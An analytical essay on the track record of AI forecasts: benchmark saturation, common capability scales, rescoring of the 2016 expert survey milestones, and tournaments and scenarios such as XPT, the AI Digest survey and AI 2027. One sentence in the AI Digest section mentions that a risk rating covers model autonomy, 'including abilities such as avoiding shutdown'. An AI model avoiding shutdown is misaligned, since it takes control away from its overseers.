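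Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, estimated how common saturation is. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce. They found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The count of 29 is rough because it depends on how they estimated chance. They replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. With the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

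The sample also probably leaves out tests that everyone had stopped using. Akhtar and colleagues took a benchmark from AI companies' reports only if it appeared in at least five reports, and they dropped any benchmark without reasonably current results.

Replacing tests in this way can make steady progress look dramatic indefinitely. Suppose models improve by exactly two units of log-odds every year. On a test that starts at 5%, the top score rises to 28%, then 74%, then 96%, and in the fourth year it gains less than four points. If designers replace the test every three years with a new one that starts at 5%, the top score on the current test will rise by an average of 30 points a year, while to anyone still following the old test, progress would seem to have stopped.

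This affects forecasts because people mostly ask forecasting questions about tests that are still in use. In this example, a forecaster who adds last year's gain in points to the current score would predict 51% for the second year, when the result is 74%. For the third year, the same method gives a forecast above 100%, when the result is 96%. If most questions are about new tests, more forecasts will be too low than too high. The AI Digest survey's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, perhaps for the same reason as the third-year forecast, since the top score was already above 70%.

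### Many benchmarks on one scale

One way round the constant change of tests is to put them all on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

log-odds of a model's score = slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

where the slope is larger when a benchmark's questions are closer together in difficulty. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

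Models that took both an old test and a new one make it possible to put the two tests on the same scale. Suppose a model scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model's log-odds are about 2 on the old test and −2 on the new one, so the new test is four units harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new test, it is two units more capable than the first. It would score about 98% on the old test, a rise of only 10 percentage points compared with 38 on the new one, but the gain on the scale is two units whichever test is used.

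Measured this way, the best models improved at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The units are arbitrary, but a year's progress was about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Scores on individual tests leapt suddenly, so this nearly straight trend is good evidence that much of the suddenness came from the tests.

Later results complicate this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared steady and accelerating trends on four measures. Three showed a clear speed-up: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The best fit had a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Filtering new tests can't easily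 explain the speed-up, because the Capabilities Index already allows for how hard each test is. But the speed-up could explain why forecasts were too slow, since anyone who extended the older trend would have expected too little progress. Todd explains his own errors in much the same way.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers.

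The main objection to common scales is that they depend on which tests people chose to build and run, even though they adjust for how hard each test is. If most of the tests are in mathematics and programming, the scale mainly measures progress in those fields. The choice of tests can also change which model ranks first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index. On software engineering tests alone, Claude leads by 167 to 164.

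Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do. They also think their scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any models had yet done well on them. Faulty questions would also make a test seem harder than it is, because the formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%. If errors held every model below about 60% on the original FrontierMath, the calculation would have treated some of those errors as difficult mathematics.

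## The 2016 survey's 32 milestones, ten years on

In 2016 a survey asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. The organisers wrote the list before anyone knew which tasks would become famous, so scoring all 32 avoids selecting for the milestones people remember. In one version of the questions, the median forecast for 28 of the tasks was ten years or less. Those dates have now passed, so truncation hardly affects the result.

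*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted answered the survey. Those contacted had published at two leading conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people were less likely to take part because they had strong views about it. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. As in the 2023 round, half the respondents named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Some tasks had only 24 respondents, or about a dozen for each version of the question.

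### Scoring the word "feasible"

In 2016, as in 2023, a task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. That suited researchers, who know more about technology than about companies' priorities, but it makes the forecasts hard to score. If an AI folds laundry as fast as a shop employee, the task is clearly feasible. If no AI has done it, the task may be out of reach, or perhaps nobody has spent a year trying. Someone who counts only public successes will therefore tend to mark too few tasks as feasible, which makes AI progress look slower than it is.

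One milestone was to outperform professional game testers at all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten the human baseline at all 57 games in a standard test set. Whether this met the milestone is arguable, because there are hundreds of Atari games. However, researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so success at these suggests that the others could be beaten too. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) concluded that the milestone was probably feasible. The survey's median respondent had given it only a 10% chance by 2021.

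### Two scorings from 2023

Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, scored the whole list in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow laboratories a year to act, he compared what AI had publicly done by then with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, while the forecasts implied about 9. He did not count the Atari task.

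To get the expected number, Levermore estimated each task's chance by eye from the three median dates and added the chances up. He put four tasks at 5%, 14 at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%:

(4 × 0.05) + (14 × 0.15) + (6 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.55) + (2 × 0.80) + (1 × 0.90) = 9.35

Drawing straight lines between the dates gives almost the same answer, 9.2.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. To test for bias, he recalculated it with every date 1.5 times as far away (0.27) and 1.5 times closer (0.29). Both scores were worse, so he found no sign that the researchers had been too cautious or too bold. The figures differ slightly between versions of his post. The summary of the version used here gives 0.26 for the later dates, and the version titled *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) gives 0.19 for the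 actual forecasts. Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, StarCraft and explaining moves in games, but in opposite directions, so the total stayed at ten.

This test for bias is weaker than it looks. Levermore rounded nearly every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a small shift in a date could move a task from 50% to 10%. Linear interpolation between the dates gives scores of about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. Differences that small, on 32 tasks, can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

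The researchers were also better at predicting how many tasks AI would do than which ones. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance would also have scored 0.22. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. The researchers therefore ranked the tasks better than chance, but lost most of the benefit by being too confident about the wrong ones.

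Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the survey's respondents expected in generating text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. On the straight-line method, the forecasts implied that AI would have done about two of the nine tasks that involve reading or writing text or code, and Levermore judged that it had done five. The forecasts implied about four of the ten tasks in games and robotics, but AI had done only one, which was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

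Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the list separately in 2023 and marked 11 tasks as done: Levermore's ten and writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. Comparing the outcomes with the median dates, he counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that were late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". Counting the disputed essay task would raise Levermore's Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24, which is about as much as the score changes when every date is made somewhat earlier or later.

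### The same list in 2022

When the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts looked much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done earlier than the new median dates and none that it had done later. For eight of the nine, the respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of AI doing them so soon. (The count is nine instead of 11 because his second table lists filming a scene from a new angle and transcribing speech as not yet done.)

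None of the 2022 median dates had arrived when Alexander was writing, so no task could have been late yet. But timing doesn't explain some of the errors. Pluribus, a poker AI, had beaten champions in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents still put the poker task in 2027. Alexander also judged that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, did five more tasks that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

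Alexander suspects that researchers give a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The 2016 answers fit this explanation, as 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. Between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had kept to the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The good total in 2016 may therefore be partly luck, because "about ten years" happened to suit many of the tasks at the time.

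Respondents had seen ChatGPT by the next round, in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the tasks and later for 11. They do not know which version of the questions gives more accurate answers.

### How many tasks to expect by mid-2026

Levermore's method can also give a probability for the tenth anniversary. The median respondent gave amateur-level translation a 50% chance within seven years and a 90% chance within 15. Ten years is three-eighths of the way from seven to 15, so the implied chance by mid-2026 was 50% + ⅜ × 40% = 65%.

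Doing this for every task gives nine tasks at 90% or more, four between 55% and 65%, 15 at exactly 50% and four at 10% or less. If the nine most likely tasks count as 90%, the expected number is

8.1 + 2.4 + 7.5 + 0.4 = 18.4

Treating the three tasks whose 90% dates fell well before 2026 as certain would raise the figure to 18.7. Allowing laboratories a year to act, as Levermore did, would lower it to about 17.4 for tasks done by the end of 2026.

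However, those figures use only the respondents who named years. The other half stated directly how likely each task was within ten years, and their median answers add up to only 12.9, which makes the average of the two totals 15.7. Both halves were random samples of the same researchers and answered logically equivalent questions. For the history essay, the respondents who named years gave a median date of 2023 for an even chance, which Alexander counted as exactly right, but the other half gave only a 25% chance by 2026. Anyone who wants to call the survey too cautious or too bold can therefore strengthen their case by choosing which half to quote.

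### What AI has done since

Nobody appears to have rescored the whole list since 2023, but two of its hardest tasks have clear new evidence.

One milestone was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard math exam for undergraduates. The median date was 35 years away, and the 10% date was 15 years away. The exam in December 2025 had 12 problems worth ten points each. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system solved eight of them in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four in the following days. *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), from the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, gives the best score among 4,335 students as 110 and the median as 2. Eight full solutions would earn 80 points, so AxiomProver did not match the best student in the time allowed.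 But the survey set no time limit, and 12 solutions would earn 120. AI therefore did the task nine and a half years after the survey, about a quarter of the time the median respondent expected.

The other task was to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that top mathematics journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The median forecast was that this would take 50 years. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. One proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been, the first result of its kind. In *The Mathocalypse*, a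 post about the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them.

These papers leave little doubt that AI can prove theorems good enough for top journals. It is less clear that AI chooses which theorems to prove. OpenAI posed the problems, although a model that proves a special case may have chosen that narrower statement itself. Whether AI proves such theorems "routinely" is also arguable, since the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, but few mathematicians would do better on a list of 4,000 open problems in every field.

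Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue in 2026. That August, after AI had solved more than a dozen open questions, Cotra said in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast was "beaten in spirit". Several people had replied that AI could not yet explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. That objection matters for Cotra's forecast, but the 2016 task required only the theorems and proofs.

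The table marks all 32 tasks, with each median forecast in years after 2016.

| Mark in late 2026 | Tasks and median forecasts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met | Poker (3), grouping images of unfamiliar objects (4.5), sorting very long lists (5), looking up facts (5), open-ended factual questions (10), questions without definite answers (10), simple Python code (10), transcribing speech (10), showing a filmed scene from a new angle (10), explaining moves in games (10) | Levermore and Alexander |
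| Met | High-school history essay (7) | Alexander |
| Met | Putnam competition (35) | Axiom Math |
| Unclear, probably met | All Atari games (10) | Grace |
| Unclear, proofs met | Publishable theorems (50) | Leech and colleagues |
| Unclear, plausible for current AI | Telephone banking (6), amateur-level translation (7), recognising an object from one picture (8), reading aloud like a voice actor (10), a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's (10) | Unmet in both 2023 scorings |
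| Unclear | Angry Birds (4), StarCraft 2 (5), half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (5), laundry (5.5), Go with limited practice (8.5), an unfamiliar game after ten minutes (10), a 5 km race on two legs (10), any LEGO set (10), learning to translate speech from subtitled films (10), a Top 40 song (10), working out the physics of a virtual world (10), a newly discovered language (20), a bestselling novel (30) | Unmet in both 2023 scorings |

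No task is marked "not met", because that would require showing that a leading laboratory could not do it within a year. The 2023 scorings show only which tasks nobody had publicly done by then. AI has improved greatly since, so it may now be able to do several tasks in the bottom row.

According to the marks, AI has done 12 of the tasks. Adding the Atari and theorem tasks makes 14, and adding the five that seem plausible for current AI makes 19. A strict reader could lower the total to ten. The Python task, for instance, required a system to write a program like quicksort given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, whereas language models were trained on data that includes quicksort programs. The sorting task likewise required a system to learn to sort without being told the form of the solution.

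A range of 12 to 19 includes both 12.9 and 18.4, so this list doesn't show a clear bias in either direction. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 tasks. A count two standard deviations above 18.4 would mean AI had done at least 24 of the 32 tasks, including ten of the 18 in the last two rows. But a count of 19 would be well above 12.9, so the respondents who gave probabilities may have been too cautious even if those who named years were not.

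### Errors at both ends

Large errors partly cancel in the totals. The respondents who named years gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being achieved by mid-2026, which implies about eight successes. AI has certainly achieved only four of the nine: poker, sorting, grouping images and looking up facts. The same respondents gave four tasks a chance of 10% or less, which implies 0.4 successes in total. Of these four, AI has done the Putnam task and at least the proving part of the theorem task.

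In Angry Birds, players fire birds from a catapult at towers of blocks. The median respondent was 90% sure that AI could beat the best human players within six years, but it still couldn't when that date passed in 2022. The median forecast for folding laundry was around the end of 2021, and that milestone was also unmet in early 2023. Respondents expected both of these milestones before the two in mathematics, but the mathematics milestones came first.

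Some of the dates for mathematics were more wrong than others, though. The 10% date for the theorem task was ten years away, so a success in late 2026 would fall close to the 10th percentile of the median forecast, which is early but not remarkable. The Putnam result came well before its 10% date, so it is stronger evidence that the respondents were too cautious about mathematics. They had time to correct this, and by 2022 the median date for the Putnam task had moved from 2051 to 2027, only slightly later than the result.

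### Tasks nobody tries

Angry Birds looks like a good task for reinforcement learning, since it has a clear score and a computer can easily play it over and over. The survey mentioned a competition for AI systems that play it, so some people did try. But the forecast was about the best-resourced laboratories, and a small team's failure is weak evidence about what such a laboratory could do in a year.

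Playing Go after limited practice is an even clearer case of a task with little reward. The survey asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. It estimated about 50,000 games for the champion Lee Sedol and a hundred million for DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten him a few months earlier. Developers who want to win have little reason to limit practice, since simulated games are easy to run. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a system beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, after playing 163 million games against itself. That is more than 3,000 times the practice the Go task would allow.

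Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would have paying customers. Planned Obsolescence describes Cotra applying the same reasoning to planning a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra was confident that AI could not yet do this alone, because the market was obvious and news of a success would have spread. Cotra was unsure about a child's birthday party, because AI seemed to have every skill needed to plan one, but setting it up to do so might take more effort and money than anyone wanted to spend. The absence of a reported success is therefore good evidence that AI can't do a task only if someone would gain from doing it and telling people.

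A complete list of milestones counts unattempted tasks as late, which biases it in the opposite direction from publicity, since a list of famous milestones would leave those tasks out. Excluding Angry Birds, limited-practice Go and learning Atari games in 20 minutes would cut the expected number of completed tasks from 18.4 to about 16, without changing the 12 that AI has done. But dropping tasks after seeing the results is also a selection effect. The same reasoning could have justified dropping poker, another game with little commercial value, if no researchers had happened to take it up. A survey could avoid the problem by asking how likely AI is to succeed if a laboratory makes a serious attempt, and then scoring only the tasks that laboratories attempt.

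### The choice of tasks

The 2016 survey's questions came from interviews with machine-learning researchers, and the list reflects what interested the field at the time. Seven of the 32 tasks involve playing games, including three of the tasks just discussed. Only one involves writing a computer program, and it is a simple program. None involves making a picture from a written description or working on a large piece of software. The list cannot count an ability as an early arrival if nobody in 2016 thought to ask about it.

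Each task also has a single threshold, and progress beyond it doesn't count. AI met the Python task by writing short sorting programs, so its later progress to software projects that take people days or weeks adds nothing to the score. By contrast, a benchmark forecast can show how far AI exceeds what people expected.

The seven game tasks have a large effect on the result. They account for 5.2 of the 18.4 successes that the forecasts implied, but AI has certainly done only one, poker, and probably a second, the full set of Atari games. The forecasts implied 13.2 successes on the other 25 tasks, and AI has done between 11 and 17 of those. If the list had included fewer games and more programming, the same researchers would probably have looked too cautious.

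## What question sets fixed in advance show

The 2016 survey polled people from one profession, and almost all its questions were about what AI would be able to do. Four later sets of forecasts also used questions written before the answers existed, but they came from other kinds of forecasters and also covered money, hardware or public opinion. A list of questions written in advance and scored in full is called a fixed question set.

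### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of 111 questions as a Metaculus tournament with prize money. They covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Some were about the top score on a benchmark, and others were about computing power, the number of new papers in a branch of machine learning, or economic figures such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them (62%) had a clear answer. A question about a number on a given date resolves whether the number is high or low, so counting only the resolved questions doesn't favour milestones that arrived early.

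To look for bias, Prieto took Metaculus' combined forecast when each question closed to new predictions and found the percentile at which the result fell. On measures where a lower number is better, Prieto reversed the scale, so a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the share of results below a given percentile and the share that fair forecasts would give. If 52% of results fell below the 40th percentile, for instance, the gap there would be 12 points.

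With 69 results, the largest gap has to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. It did not, so Prieto found no evidence of bias in the whole set. This doesn't show that there was no bias, because as many as 45 of the 69 results (65%) could have beaten the median forecast and the set would still have passed the test.

The differences between categories were clearer. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic figures, but by no more than chance could explain. In a regression, results in each of the other three categories fell at significantly lower percentiles than the benchmark results did (p < 0.01), although the regression treated every question as independent evidence.

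The results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. Prieto doubted this interpretation because some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI. Several were about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. These machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones don't have GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. The number of papers that appear in six months may also depend more on conference dates than on how fast a field is growing.

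Dropping the doubtful questions would make forecasters look more cautious overall. But other computing questions were about GPU performance per dollar, which matters directly to AI developers. Some of the forecasts that were too bullish were also very wrong. When a result fell short of the median, it was more likely to land below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many results would land between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

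Most of these questions came due before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 or soon after, so they provide little evidence about the years in which Todd and others think forecasters were slowest. Other Metaculus records from the earlier period don't show excessive caution either. Prieto found no evidence of bias in forecasts on 34 resolved questions from a series that top Metaculus users and AI safety experts forecast in late 2019 and early 2020. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that Metaculus users had expected faster progress than occurred.

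Forecasts can be unbiased and still inaccurate. About 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was well below the average for number questions on the site. Metaculus published a more favourable analysis in 2023, covering all 152 of its resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, its weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.182, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Those questions covered laws, export bans, company strategy and funding as well as AI capabilities. The Brier score also doesn't show whether the errors leaned towards fast or slow progress.

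### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2.3% olympiad forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about long-term dangers to humanity. It was not mainly about AI, and its questions also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only 38 of the 172 questions (22%) had resolved by mid-2025, and many of the others concern 2030 or later.

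The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome for four AI results. Three are scores on the language-model benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
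| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to scores at least as high as the models achieved, calibrated forecasts would average about 50% over many questions. The experts' average of 24.6% then means that results fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecasts, and the superforecasters' 9.7% means that results fell at about the 90th percentile of theirs. For calibrated forecasts, the average of four independent results has a standard deviation of about 14 percentile points. The experts' average is therefore 1.8 standard deviations above the 50th percentile, which could be bad luck, and the superforecasters' is 2.8 above, which is much harder to attribute to luck. The evidence is weaker than this for both groups because the three benchmarks measured the same generation of language models, so the results are not fully independent.

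The olympiad question also differs from those that asked for a score on a fixed date. It asked in which year AI would win gold, so if AI had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open and nobody could have scored it. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. Both groups still look too cautious without their most famous miss.

The Institute says that the resolved questions covered AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators". The average over four results may therefore differ from the average over every AI question in the tournament. Anyone who quotes it as the overall result for AI is assuming that any other AI questions had similar results.

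The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide direct air capture would remove from the atmosphere. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high and the experts' was 60 times as high. A general habit of underestimating technology can't explain both these errors and the AI ones.

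The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six of these comparisons. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on the four AI results but less accurate on the two climate ones. The experts' better record on AI may therefore come partly from specialists' optimism about their own subjects, which happened to be more accurate for AI because the field moved quickly.

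Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who learned from such questions that change is usually slow would do well in most subjects but poorly on AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend.

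### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's questions reflected the concerns of people who think AI could soon automate AI research, with dangerous results. About half were about benchmarks related to such research, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public concern. The respondents also came largely from that community, since the AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

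Because the deadline was only a year away, ten of the 11 questions resolved, leaving only one unresolved question to distort the count. The table shows the seven questions that asked for a number. The last column covers the minority of respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
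| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
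| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Across the benchmark questions, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, and the share in the table may predate that change. People who gave a range may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a large, general tendency to underestimate benchmark progress.

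The near-perfect FrontierMath median depended on the mix of two groups of forecasters. Those who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

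Some of the scores are less comparable than they appear. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer, untested models might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score is partly for a different test. The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 88%, but the models Epoch AI had run could solve only 87% of the problems even with their successes combined.

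The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which tests models on hacking tasks. Many respondents expected a low published score even if models improved, because they thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. Others expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

The forecasts missed revenue by much more. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling from the correct start would have given $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for only about $3 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, faster than these respondents assumed.

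Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose by about half, but the median respondent had expected it to become four or five times as large. The people who expected AI to matter most underestimated how much customers would spend on it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

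The risk ratings are harder to interpret. Besides the 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, which includes abilities such as avoiding shutdown. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts implied about 1.6 increases on average, and about a 12% chance of all three if the decisions were independent. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were cautious, and it is weaker still because the decisions were probably linked, since one company judged its own models under one set of rules.

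Many respondents explained the 30% by arguing that AI could do little to help an expert invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also get the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition. Some of the error therefore came from focusing on the harder of two ways the event could happen.

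### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a set of predictions by one small team, and team members graded it themselves. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they took twice as long. In the scenario, OpenAI's value rises from $300 billion at publication in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI actually reached $500 billion in October, so a rise predicted to take two months took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

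The overall pace of 65% depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, so that a category with many predictions would not dominate, and got figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They think the lower figures are the better guide. Their preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

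Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was most clearly slower than predicted. In the scenario, the top score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The real score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

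Even when a forecast is written in advance, people can choose which version of it to compare with the results. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team first published, which contained an error. A reader could therefore report that AI had kept pace with the forecast or that it had progressed about a third more slowly. Another miss came from a revised starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was only about what they had first assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

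Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions did better, by its writers' own judgement. It predicted that agents for everyday computer tasks would struggle to find users in mid-2025 while coding agents began to transform programming, and Lifland and Kokotajlo marked both predictions as broadly right. Such judgements leave more room for interpretation than numerical comparisons do, especially when forecasters grade themselves.

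Progress at 65% of this scenario's pace is still very fast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Even the later range begins before 2030, the AI Digest respondents' median date for human-level AI.

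In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast based on METR's study of Anthropic. They estimated from METR's figures that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

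The November estimate that AI was five months ahead of the scenario concerns only one quantity, so it does not change the 65% or 75% figures, which average many predictions. The estimate also depends on a rough measurement. If progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.24, and there would be much less to explain with the model. The team now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

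### Whose forecasts AI beats

AI can beat one group's forecasts and fall short of another's on the same question, so a report that AI beat "the forecasts" is incomplete unless it identifies the forecasters. For 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that OpenAI alone would earn $18 billion a year, more than the AI Digest respondents' median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Actual revenue beat the survey forecast by a wide margin and the scenario's by a little. Both groups forecast higher scores on SWE-Bench Verified than AI achieved.

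Forecasters in different sets also answered at different times, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from who they were or when they answered. Participants in the 2022 tournament answered before ChatGPT existed and forecast two or three years ahead. The AI Digest respondents forecast only one year ahead, after seeing two more years of progress and, in many cases, o3. Their benchmark forecasts may have been better as much because of the shorter horizon and newer information as because of their greater belief in AI. Differences within a set are safer evidence, because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time.

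In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were clearly less accurate than experts on the four AI results. Across all resolved questions, however, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects.

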